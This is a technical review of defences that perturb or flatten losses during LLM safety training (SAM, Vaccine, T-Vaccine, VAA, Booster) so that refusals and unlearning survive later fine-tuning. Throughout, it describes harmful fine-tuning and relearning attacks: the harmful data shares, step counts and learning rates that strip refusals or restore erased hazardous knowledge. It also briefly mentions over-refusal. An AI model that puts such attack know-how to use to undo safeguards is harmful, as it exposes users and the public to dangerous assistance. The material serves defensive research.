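# Sharpness-aware and perturbation-based training for safety that survives fine-tuning

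## What must safety training survive, and what is a flat minimum?

Safety training aims to stop a language model from helping with harmful requests. The model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. After the developer has trained the model, companies and hobbyists usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own data to suit a particular job. This changes the same weights that store the safety training, so a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals or restore knowledge that the developer had tried to erase.

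Several research groups have proposed methods that perturb the model during safety training, or steer it towards weights around which some loss is flat, in the hope that later changes will do less damage. Whether this works depends on what kind of training comes afterwards and on which loss is flat.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training is mostly ordinary supervised learning. The developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to produce it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the procedure this way and studies its main side effect, over-refusal. The model learns to associate refusal with innocent cues that happen to occur in the harmful prompts, so it also refuses harmless requests that contain those cues.

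Training lowers the loss, which for a prompt x and a target answer y is −log p(y | x; θ), where θ is the model's weights and p is the probability the model gives to the answer. A refusal with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while a refusal with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The alignment loss is the average loss over harmful prompts paired with refusals. The harmful loss is the average over harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, and an attacker wants it to be low. The two usually move in opposite directions, but both are high if a model answers every harmful prompt with gibberish.

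Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. It may even leave the recognition of harm in place after the refusals have gone: *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points to evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful internally and answer it all the same. Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for it as a layer behind refusals, because a user who tricks an unlearned model into complying will find that the hazardous knowledge is missing. Their method pushes the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) off course on hazardous text and holds them steady on ordinary text. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the general problem as minimising

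forget loss + λ × retain loss

where the forget loss covers the data to remove, the retain loss covers data whose effect should stay, and λ sets the balance. The retain loss can be the usual training loss. The forget loss varies by method. One popular choice, negative preference optimisation, treats the forget data purely as examples of answers to avoid.

Later training undoes refusals and unlearning the same way earlier training produced them, by changing the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for a weight change Δθ that minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the new examples. No term in that sum protects refusals. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that the loss on the original refusal data grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, while accuracy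 on the customer's task hardly moved, so a provider who checks only task accuracy would miss the damage. Unlearned models are vulnerable to relearning attacks, in which training on a few dozen samples of the removed material can bring the knowledge back.

### Who controls the later training

Many companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the provider trains the model and hosts the result, and the customer never sees the weights. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only setting they could vary was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The danger therefore comes from the data, whether or not the customer intends harm. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models the data as n examples, of which a share p is harmful, and assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest. The default is 1,000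 examples with 10% harmful. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with plain refusal training gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of harmful test prompts. This rose to 33.7% at the default and 61.7% when 20% of the data was harmful.

The provider has an advantage because it chooses the learning rate (the size of each training step) and can reweight suspicious examples or mix refusals into the customer's data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) assume this full control in *Antibody*. The provider can also act earlier, in the alignment stage, before any customer arrives. This requires extra computation only once, whereas a defence during fine-tuning requires it for every job. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a defence fixed in advance may fail against more training steps or a larger learning rate.

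Refusals can also weaken when the training data contains nothing harmful, in which case there is no attacker to catch and no harmful example to filter out. Qi and colleagues reported this for widely used instruction datasets, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 harmless examples can be enough. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on school mathematics, though a smaller one than harmful data causes. In the *Vaccine* experiments, however, harmless data did not effectively break refusals on any of three customer datasets, and the 1.3% from *Booster* fits that result. Differences in training set-up may explain some of this variation. Guo and colleagues saw the worst collapse when they updated every weight on general instructions, whereas *Booster* used a small learning rate and LoRA, a technique that freezes the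 original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because *RefusalGuard* found its losses with LoRA too.

Public weights are the hardest case because anyone can download the model, choose the data, number of steps, learning rate and weights to update, and try again if an attempt fails. The developer cannot watch or intervene, so the whole defence has to be in the weights at release. Li and colleagues presented unlearning mainly as a tool for providers who keep their weights private. A relearning attack that optimises the weights directly is a harsher test than that use requires, but it is the relevant test for an open release.

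### Slope, curvature and sharpness

Picture a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(100x² + y²)

The gradient is the vector of slopes in each direction, here (100x, y). It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes. Here it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These two numbers are its eigenvalues, and they give the curvatures along x and y. The minimum is at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. Moving 0.1 from there along x raises the loss by 0.5, a hundred times more than the 0.005 increase from moving the same distance along y.

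Sharpness is how much the loss changes within a small distance of the current weights, and flatness is its opposite. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. In the example, the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while the average increase over all directions is about 0.25. If we add 998 more weights that behave like y, the worst step still raises the loss by 0.5, but the average increase falls to roughly 0.0055, because a random direction barely changes x. A model's loss can therefore barely change under random noise but rise sharply along one direction. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so tests with random noise are of little use for predicting its effects.

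For language models many papers use the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define it for a prompt x as

F = average of g gᵀ, with g = ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

where the average runs over answers y that the model itself produces, and then over the prompts of interest. F measures how strongly the model's output distribution reacts to a weight change in each direction. If the model starts out fitting its alignment data exactly, a small change Δθ raises the alignment loss by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. That is the two-weight example again, with F in the place of the Hessian. The assumption of an exact fit is an idealisation, and the formula holds only for small moves. Springer and colleagues add that such matrices usually have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero: a few directions like x, and a vast number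 flatter than y. Guo and colleagues take the largest eigenvalue, which they compute on refusals for each block of the network, as their measure of sharpness.

Sharpness figures depend on how the parameters are scaled, so comparing them can mislead. In the example, substituting x = u/10 turns the loss into ½(u² + y²), a round bowl whose largest curvature is 1, although the model computes exactly what it did before. Neural networks allow similar rescalings between layers, so the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and of F can change without any change in behaviour. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, therefore rely mainly on measures that rescaling does not affect. Even with these measures, they found that image classifiers trained with standard regularisation often ended up in sharper minima than classifiers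 trained without it, and often had better accuracy and robustness. These results count against treating low sharpness as good in itself, though they do not concern safety.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, had no attacker in mind. They wanted image classifiers that do better on new pictures. Their method, SAM, replaces the loss at the current weights w with the worst loss nearby:

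min over w of ( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) )

Here ε is a trial change to the weights, and the perturbation radius ρ is the size of the largest change that training simulates. The inner maximum equals L(w) plus a sharpness term, which is the largest increase in loss within that radius, so SAM lowers the loss and the sharpness together.

Finding the true maximum over billions of weights at every step would be hopeless. Foret and colleagues treat the loss near w as a straight slope, L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w). On a slope the worst move of a given length is directly uphill, which gives

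ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

or the radius times the normalised gradient. Each update then runs as follows. Compute the gradient at w, move to w + ε̂, compute the gradient there, go back to w, and take the training step with the second gradient. Two gradient computations in place of one roughly double the cost.

Putting ε̂ back into the straight-slope formula shows what SAM adds to the loss:

L(w + ε̂) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖

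To first order, then, SAM is ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. Fan and colleagues derive this for the forget loss. They also show that the derivative of the penalty contains the Hessian multiplied by the gradient's direction, which is how SAM can reduce curvature while computing only gradients.

The two-weight example shows the limits of the approximation. At the point (0.1, 0.1) the gradient's length is about 10, so with ρ = 0.05 the formula predicts an increase of 0.5. The actual increase is 0.625, and the difference comes from curvature. At the exact minimum the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no increase, although a step of 0.05 along x raises the loss by 0.125. Real training uses noisy gradients from small batches, which are seldom exactly zero, so SAM still has a direction in which to perturb the weights. But SAM directly penalises slope, at a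 distance ρ that its designer chose, and a long fine-tuning run can move the weights much further than that.

### Which loss is flat?

Fan and colleagues turn SAM into a defence by treating its inner maximization as a relearning attack. If relearning is the reverse of forgetting, the strongest attack within the radius is the weight perturbation that most increases the forget loss. *Vaccine* applies the same min-max idea to the alignment loss, but searches for the worst-case perturbation in the activations instead of the weights.

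The harmful loss needs more care, because a safe model sits high up on it. An attacker wants to go down. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly define its sharpness as the largest decrease within the radius:

L_harm(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(φ)

where φ ranges over nearby weights. SAM's sharpness is the largest increase. To first order both equal ρ times the gradient's length, so the formulas nearly coincide, and what changes is the landscape. Flatness of the alignment loss means the floor of a wide valley. Flatness of the harmful loss means a plateau, on which harmful examples produce small gradients and so move the weights little. Flattening alone would not keep the model up there, and Nguyen and colleagues depend on the alignment loss to do that. Low curvature would be the wrong target as well: a straight ramp has no curvature at all and still gives an attacker a strong gradient.

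Guo and colleagues flatten a different loss, the one on the customer's own task. During fine-tuning, they use adaptive SAM, a variant of SAM that scales the perturbation to the size of the weights.

| Loss | Who flattens it, and how | Position of a safe model | What flatness would mean for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss | *Vaccine*, by Huang and colleagues: perturbs activations in the alignment stage | Valley floor | Small disturbances, whatever their source, leave refusals likely; the attacker must push the model further |
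| Harmful loss | *Booster*, by Huang and colleagues, and *Antibody*, by Nguyen and colleagues: penalise the drop in loss after a simulated harmful step | High plateau | Harmful examples give weak gradients, so the attack starts slowly |
| Forget loss | Fan and colleagues: apply SAM to the weights during unlearning | Valley floor | Nearby weights remain unlearned; the attacker must leave the neighbourhood |
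| Customer's task loss | Guo and colleagues: apply adaptive SAM during fine-tuning | No fixed position; fine-tuning lowers this loss | No direct obstacle; any benefit to refusals is a side effect, and an attacker who runs the training can leave it out |

The protection each row offers depends on the threat setting. A plateau may stop a customer whose fine-tuning job ends after a fixed number of steps, but an attacker with the weights can train for longer or raise the learning rate. Weak gradients on harmful examples don't protect safety during harmless fine-tuning, because the data contains no such examples, but a wide valley in the alignment loss could.

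### Measures and data

The harmful score is the usual measure for fine-tuning services. In *Booster*, a moderation model judges the answers to 1,000 harmful test instructions, and the harmful score is the percentage it marks unsafe. The instructions and the moderation model both come from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 333,963 labelled question–answer pairs (99,734 of them distinct) across 14 categories of harm. Its annotators agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" about 82% of the time, so small gaps between scores mean little. BeaverTails also supplies the refusal examples, the harmful examples for the defence, and the harmful examples in the simulated customer's upload. The two sets of harmful examples do not overlap, but they come from the same distribution, which makes the test easier than an attack with unfamiliar material.

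Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely, according to a judge. Guo and colleagues compute it on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful instructions, with a commercial language model as the judge. An attack success rate of 30% is therefore not equivalent to a harmful score of 30.

Fan and colleagues measure unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy on questions from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing and guesses scores about 0.75 on effectiveness, which is in practice the score to expect from complete removal. Li and colleagues caution that a model that answers well may still lack the reasoning to use the knowledge.

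Two datasets recur as the customer's task. SST2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems. The choice affects the results. Under the same default attack in *Booster*, an undefended Llama2-7B (an open model from Meta) ended with a harmful score of 33.7 when the task was SST2 and 14.8 when it was GSM8K. Its task accuracy was 93% on SST2 and 15% on GSM8K, so accuracy on GSM8K has little room to fall if a defence makes the model worse at the customer's task.

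## Does perturbing a model's activations during alignment protect it?

Vaccine, by Huang and colleagues, started this line of work, and later papers routinely use it as a baseline. Its hypothesis is that refusals fail because fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the activations that harmful prompts produce, eventually so far that they no longer carry the information that leads to a refusal. Vaccine therefore perturbs the activations during refusal training, so that the model learns to refuse despite the perturbation.

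### Harmful embedding drift

To measure the shift, Huang and colleagues ran the prompts from refusal training through the model before and after fine-tuning. Each time they recorded the hidden embeddings, which they define as the outputs of the attention layers (the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens). Embedding drift is the L2 distance between the two sets of embeddings, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

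When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on SST2 mixed with harmful examples, both embedding drift and the alignment loss grew with the share of harmful examples. Within a run, the two rose at roughly the same time, with drift starting to climb around step 1,000 and the alignment loss after about step 1,500. They named the effect harmful embedding drift and conjectured that it causes refusals to fail.

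Fine-tuning changes weights, so the link to activations needs a line of algebra. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to that matrix. The new output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

which is the old output plus a perturbation, ΔWx. The next layer receives this disturbed output and adds a perturbation of its own. A provider cannot know ΔW before the customer's data arrives, but it can train the model to tolerate added vectors of a given size.

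### Training under the worst perturbation

Vaccine looks for weights w that keep the alignment loss low under the most damaging perturbation within a radius ρ:

min over w of ( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the alignment loss with ε_l added to the output of each layer l )

Here ε stands for the perturbations of all the layers together, and the single radius ρ limits their combined length. Treating the loss as a straight slope, as SAM does, gives a closed form for the inner maximum:

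ε_l = ρ ∇_l L / ‖∇L‖

where ∇_l L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, and ‖∇L‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. Layers with larger gradients get a larger share of the radius. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, the joint length would be 5, and a radius of 2 would split into perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.6.

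As in SAM, each training step needs two forward and backward passes. The first finds the gradient at every layer's output, which determines the perturbations. The second applies them in its forward pass, then computes the gradient that updates the weights. On Llama2-7B, this increased the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds and memory use by about 0.1 GB. The perturbations are used only during alignment, so they don't slow the finished model.

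Vaccine perturbs the activations, whereas SAM perturbs the weights, so to first order Vaccine flattens the alignment loss as a function of the activations. Its perturbations imitate fine-tuning imperfectly. Fine-tuning produces one weight change, ΔW, that acts on every prompt, but Vaccine computes a new perturbation ε for each batch, and there may be no single weight change that would produce them all. In that respect, the perturbations are harsher than real fine-tuning. They can also be milder, because their norm never exceeds ρ, while real drift accumulates over thousands of steps.

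### The original gain

In the headline result, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 42.8 with Vaccine and 52.6 with ordinary refusal training, a difference of 9.8 points. Accuracy on SST2 was 93.0% with Vaccine and 94.8% without. The model was Llama2-7B, aligned on 2,000 refusals and then fine-tuned with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 SST2 examples, 5% of them harmful. With 20% harmful data, Vaccine's advantage shrank to 3.4 points. The advantage also varied by task, from 3.4 points on GSM8K to 13.8 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

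Much of this gain has little to do with harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine was already 6.2 points better after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data (42.4 against 48.6), so the harmful examples account for only 3.6 of the 9.8 points. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before any customer fine-tuning. Both models answered more than 40% of unseen harmful prompts unsafely even without harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, although their loss on the training refusals was close to zero. Vaccine may have helped the refusals generalise to new prompts, which is what Foret and colleagues designed SAM to do for images.

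Some of the gain may also be noise. With 500 test prompts and scores near 50, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. To save time, Huang and colleagues also tried computing the perturbation only at regular intervals. Perturbing every 100 steps gave a harmful score of 51.0, compared with 50.4 for perturbing at every step and 59.2 for ordinary refusal training. Perturbing every 10,000 steps gave 53.2. Alignment lasts 20,000 steps at their default settings, so if they ran the published pseudocode, that run had only two perturbed steps and still scored six points lower than ordinary refusal training. Robustness training can hardly explain that difference, but variation between runs could.

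The experiments that varied the radius, ρ, are more favourable to Vaccine. At ρ = 1 or below, the harmful score stayed between 54 and 57, about the same as without Vaccine. It then fell steadily, to 49.0 at ρ = 2 and 44.2 at ρ = 10, where SST2 accuracy had dropped to 89%. Random noise worked less well. Noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 37.2 left the model with 56.4% accuracy on a task with two possible answers, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer properly.

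### Vaccine as a baseline

In the *Antibody* experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that Vaccine left the model more harmful after fine-tuning than ordinary refusal training did. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with 20% harmful data, and the average harmful score was 40.86 with Vaccine and 33.57 with refusal training. More than half of the difference came from AlpacaEval (55.94 against 39.48), the only task they ran with a single random seed and for 100 epochs instead of 20. On the other three tasks, the average gap was about 4 points, and the GSM8K scores were nearly tied.

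Other groups had better results with Vaccine. It beat ordinary refusal training in experiments reported in *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) and *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). The table gives harmful scores after fine-tuning.

| Source | Model and tasks | Harmful share | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine |
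|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B, SST2 | 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama2-7B, SST2 | 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama2-7B, four tasks, all weights trained | 10% | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B, four tasks | 10% | 70.7 | 62.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, four tasks | 20% | 33.6 | 40.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B, three tasks | 20% | 26.5 | 25.5 |
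| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, three tasks | 20% | 37.6 | 47.2 |

The larger share of harmful data is an obvious possible explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues varied that share on GSM8K, Vaccine was ahead at 5% and 10% but slightly behind at 25%. Its advantage had also shrunk at higher shares in the original experiments. Liu and colleagues, however, found a far bigger gain at 20% harmful data than at 10%, with their Vaccine model scoring 45.7 against 71.9 at 20%.

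The studies also used different data. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the filtered BeaverTails sets in several earlier papers, including *Booster*, overlap between alignment, attack and evaluation, even though *Booster* was meant to keep its harmful examples apart. They therefore built three separate sets. Overlap could inflate the results of any method that makes a model retain the specific refusals it memorised. Liu and colleagues used the older data, as did Chen and colleagues. But Vaccine still gained 8 points in the tests by Lu and colleagues, who also kept their attack and evaluation examples separate.

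Training settings may matter more. Huang and colleagues warned that a smaller learning rate or a larger batch can easily leave alignment stuck at a high training loss, and that this happens more often with Vaccine. Nguyen and colleagues halved the original learning rate and used a batch size of 16 instead of 5. But their Vaccine model scored only 1.3 after clean fine-tuning on GSM8K, so its alignment had not failed outright. They also used LoRA matrices of rank 32 instead of 8, which gives both alignment and the attack more parameters to train.

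The remaining possible explanation is the perturbation radius ρ, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report for Vaccine. The original experiments show no clear benefit at ρ = 1 or below, so a small radius could remove the gain, although it would not obviously make the model worse than the baseline. Activations also differ in scale between models, so a fixed radius perturbs some models relatively more than others, which might contribute to the difference in results between Qwen and Gemma. A sweep over ρ on the separated data would distinguish this explanation from the others. On current evidence, Vaccine usually helps by 3 to 8 points when 10% of the data is harmful, but a provider could not rely on that gain after changing the model or the training recipe.

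### Does drift cause the loss of refusals?

Drift and harm rise together, but a larger share of harmful data could cause both. Huang and colleagues found that drift also grew with this share in a model that had never been trained to refuse, and so had no refusals to lose. They also found that Vaccine reduces both drift and harm. This comes closer to testing whether drift causes harm, but Vaccine changes much else about the model, including how well it refuses before any attack.

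Lu and colleagues tested the claim by training a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its internal representations could drift from those of the aligned model. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Ordinary fine-tuning on a benign task produced more drift than this. So a model can lose its refusals without drifting further, and the size of the drift is a poor measure of the damage. Drift may still matter, because the model had already drifted by 35 by the time the harmful score began to rise. The test also used a constraint that is absent when customers upload data to a fine-tuning service.

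Measuring only how far activations drift leaves out the direction of the drift, which may be what matters. *RefusalGuard* tracks how much of a harmful prompt's activation lies along a set of directions associated with refusal. Two models' activations can drift equally far while only one model loses that component. *RefusalGuard* also considers whether fine-tuning changes the refusal directions themselves, which would weaken refusals in a way that cannot be detected from a single distance.

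The layer at which drift occurs also matters. Lu and colleagues tried penalising drift on harmful prompts at one layer at a time. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at the final layer, whose output directly determines the next token. Their explanation is that the layers after a constrained one can rebuild the harmful answer. These results support a narrower version of the hypothesis, since drift in the final state on harmful prompts does seem to matter, even though total drift across the network is not very informative.

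Alignment loss is only loosely related to harmfulness. In the radius experiments of Huang and colleagues, raising ρ from 0.1 to 1 cut the alignment loss after fine-tuning from 0.030 to 0.0075, but the harmful score barely moved (56.8 to 54.4). Raising ρ from 1 to 10 slightly increased that loss, yet the harmful score fell by 10 points. A model can retain almost all the refusals it was trained on and still answer new harmful prompts, so Vaccine's benefit, where it exists, may come from something other than the stability it was designed to provide.

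### Choosing which layers and examples to protect

Liu and colleagues found that perturbing about the first 20 layers of Llama2-7B gave a harmful score of 14.6, while perturbing all 32 gave 23.75. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful examples. The researchers' method, T-Vaccine, perturbs and trains only eight layers at each training step and freezes the rest. It samples these layers with probabilities proportional to the length of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers, and recomputes the probabilities from time to time.

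Freezing layers cut peak memory from 34.25 to 23.45 GB, enough to fit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card. T-Vaccine's harmful score on SST2 averaged 19.8 across harmful data shares from 0 to 40%, compared with 28.0 for Vaccine. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to not perturbing layers that have little to do with safety. Some of the gain may instead come from perturbing the early layers more strongly, because each layer receives a larger perturbation when fewer layers share the same radius ρ. Unlike Vaccine, T-Vaccine also needs a set of harmful answers to choose the layers.

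Chen and colleagues looked at the alignment data instead. They fine-tuned an aligned model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples and counted how often its answer to each alignment prompt switched from safe to harmful. They labeled a prompt "vulnerable" if its answer switched at least once. Largely the same prompts were vulnerable across different customer tasks and proportions of harmful data, so a provider can find most of them before it sees a customer's data. The loss on the vulnerable prompts was also more sensitive to weight changes. These prompts were the smaller group, so they have little influence over the average loss in ordinary training.

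Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) corrects the imbalance with a sampler that learns, during alignment, to draw more often from whichever group the model currently handles worse. For the chosen group it takes a SAM-style step in the weights, so the method returns from perturbing activations to perturbing weights. The loss it minimises is

(1 − λ) × loss at the current weights + λ × loss at the perturbed weights

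with λ rising from 0 to 1 over the run. The model thus learns to refuse first and becomes robust later. Because early steps often skip the perturbation, the cost is about 1.5 times that of ordinary training, against twice for Vaccine.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, not just LoRA additions, for five epochs with 10% harmful data. Averaged over four tasks, the harmful score was 24.8 with VAA, 31.3 with Vaccine and 34.5 with ordinary refusal training. On SST2, removing the groups raised VAA's score from 20.0 to 26.4, close to Vaccine's 27.7. So perturbing weights protected about as well as perturbing activations here, and the choice of examples mattered more. Training on the vulnerable group alone gave a worse score, 29.3, so the model needs to train on the other refusals too. The groups found with Llama2 also worked for aligning Qwen2.5-7B, whose harmful score after five epochs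 fell from 33.1 to 22.1. VAA still protected less well when more of the data was harmful, and its score on SST2 rose from 12.4 with clean data to 25.3 with 20% harmful examples.

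## Does flattening the loss on harmful answers slow an attack?

Vaccine and VAA perturb the model while it learns to refuse, but they don't penalise it for how easily it could learn harmful answers. Booster, a later method from the Vaccine group, adds this penalty during the alignment stage. It simulates one step of training on harmful answers and penalises the model according to how much the loss on those answers falls.

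Huang and colleagues based the method on a comparison of two fine-tuning runs on an aligned Llama2-7B, one using only harmful examples and the other only SST2. The harmful examples quickly lowered the harmful loss, even on harmful text the model had not seen, and the harmful score rose. SST2 raised the harmful loss slightly and left the harmful score almost unchanged. They concluded that in a mixed dataset, it is the steps on harmful examples that make the model less safe. That conclusion fits SST2, but the results on benign fine-tuning showed that it does not fit every harmless dataset.

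### One simulated harmful step

Let f(w) be the alignment loss and h(w) the harmful loss at weights w. Booster minimises

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − αu) ], where u = ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

The unit vector u points uphill on the harmful loss, so w − αu is the model after a step of length α downhill, the direction an attacker's training would take. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss from that step, and λ sets how heavily the drop counts. The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

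Treating the harmful loss as a straight slope, as SAM does with its own loss, gives h(w − αu) ≈ h(w) − α‖∇h(w)‖. The added term is then about

λα‖∇h(w)‖

To first order, Booster is therefore refusal training plus a penalty on the length of the harmful gradient. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) had already applied this kind of penalty to ordinary training, and showed that SAM is the special case in which the penalty's weight equals the perturbation radius. SAM lowers both a loss and its slope, but Booster penalises only the slope of the harmful loss, because lowering the loss itself would teach the model to give harmful answers.

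To train on this objective, Booster needs the gradient of the bracket. The exact gradient includes a second-order term for how the direction u turns as w changes. Computing that term requires the Hessian, so Huang and colleagues drop it and treat the direction as fixed. SAM also drops a Hessian term, as *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) sets out. The update becomes

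w ← w − η [ ∇f(w) + λ ( ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αu) ) ]

where η is the learning rate. Each update requires three gradients:

1. the alignment gradient, on a batch of refusals;
2. the harmful gradient at the current weights, on a batch of harmful answers;
3. the harmful gradient on the same batch after the simulated step.

Booster then returns to the original weights and takes one training step with the combination.

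For small steps, using the difference between two gradients is nearly equivalent to penalising a gradient's length. Moving a distance α along u changes the harmful gradient by about αHu, where H is the Hessian of the harmful loss, and Hu is exactly the derivative of the gradient's length. This approximation drops a term of order α², which matters little when α is small. That term also has the gradient's length in its denominator, so the approximation gets worse as the method succeeds and the harmful gradient shrinks.

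The gradient difference measures how much the slope of the harmful loss changes along a harmful step. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of how fast the step makes progress, but that description fits the drop in loss better. Where the loss falls in a straight line, the gradient difference is zero however steep the slope, so Booster's penalty can act only where the harmful loss curves.

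The step must also be short. Suppose the harmful loss is the two-weight loss from earlier, L = ½(100x² + y²), and the starting point is (0.1, 0.1). A downhill step of 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.375, where the straight-slope formula predicts 0.5. A step of 0.2 crosses the valley and lands near x = −0.1, where the loss is almost the same as at the start. The drop is then close to zero, and so is the penalty, although the slope is as steep as before. With too large a step, Booster can therefore treat a narrow valley as if it were flat.

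### Results across tasks and models

In the default test, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 SST2 samples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score was 8.3 with Booster, 28.3 with Vaccine and 33.7 with ordinary refusal training. All three models reached about 93% accuracy on SST2. Access to harmful answers alone cannot explain Booster's lower score, because RepNoise also uses them, to scramble the model's internal representations, and it scored 32.1.

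The table shows these harmful scores, from runs with 10% harmful data, beside scores from re-runs by Nguyen and colleagues, who used 20% harmful data and their non-overlapping datasets. In the AGNEWS task, the model sorts news articles by topic.

| Model and task | Ordinary, 10% | Vaccine, 10% | Booster, 10% | Ordinary, 20% | Vaccine, 20% | Booster, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 14.3 |
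| Llama2-7B, AGNEWS | 30.7 | 25.2 | 7.1 | 34.6 | 39.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 43.4 | 36.7 | 39.5 | 55.9 | 36.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 64.3 | 45.0 | 11.2 | 40.8 | 51.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 4.0 |

Booster beat ordinary refusal training in every row of both studies, so overlap between datasets cannot explain most of its gain. Chance cannot explain most of it either. Huang and colleagues reported both 8.3 and 4.0 for what appear to be identical default settings, but most of the gaps in the table are far larger than that difference.

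On GSM8K, Booster and Vaccine scored nearly the same at 10% harmful data. The main comparison by Huang and colleagues gives lower scores for this task, with 14.8 for ordinary training, 3.7 for Vaccine and 6.4 for Booster. But their more detailed GSM8K results give 14.8 for ordinary training at 5% harmful data and 23.2 at 10%, so the 14.8 in the main comparison probably comes from the 5% attack.

Gains are clearly weakest on AlpacaEval, at only 4.0 points in one study and 2.6 in the other. Its fine-tuning runs are much longer, at about 7,000 steps against 2,000 in the Booster experiments. Its open-ended instructions are also much closer in form to harmful requests than a sentiment task is, so training on them may affect how the model answers those requests too. Either difference could explain the small gains, but neither study separated their effects.

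Tests of Booster by other groups, using different attacks, are less favourable. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained the last five layers of two newer models on 100 harmful examples. Booster lowered the attack success rate in five of six comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 37% to 10% on one set of harmful prompts but only from 74% to 62% on another. The exception was Qwen3-14B on BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 21.5% to 30%. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that Booster does about as well as ordinary refusal training when an attacker trains all the weights.

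Booster's three gradients make alignment slower. Alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster, 1.06 with Vaccine and 0.54 with ordinary training, and Booster used 8.5 GB more memory than ordinary training. Nguyen and colleagues measured a larger difference in time, with 5.09 hours for Booster and 1.00 for ordinary training. Fine-tuning a customer's model afterward takes no longer than it would without Booster. Booster did little damage to general ability. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma2-9B answered 13.4% of GSM8K questions correctly when aligned with Booster, compared with 13.8% after ordinary refusal training and 9.5% after Vaccine.

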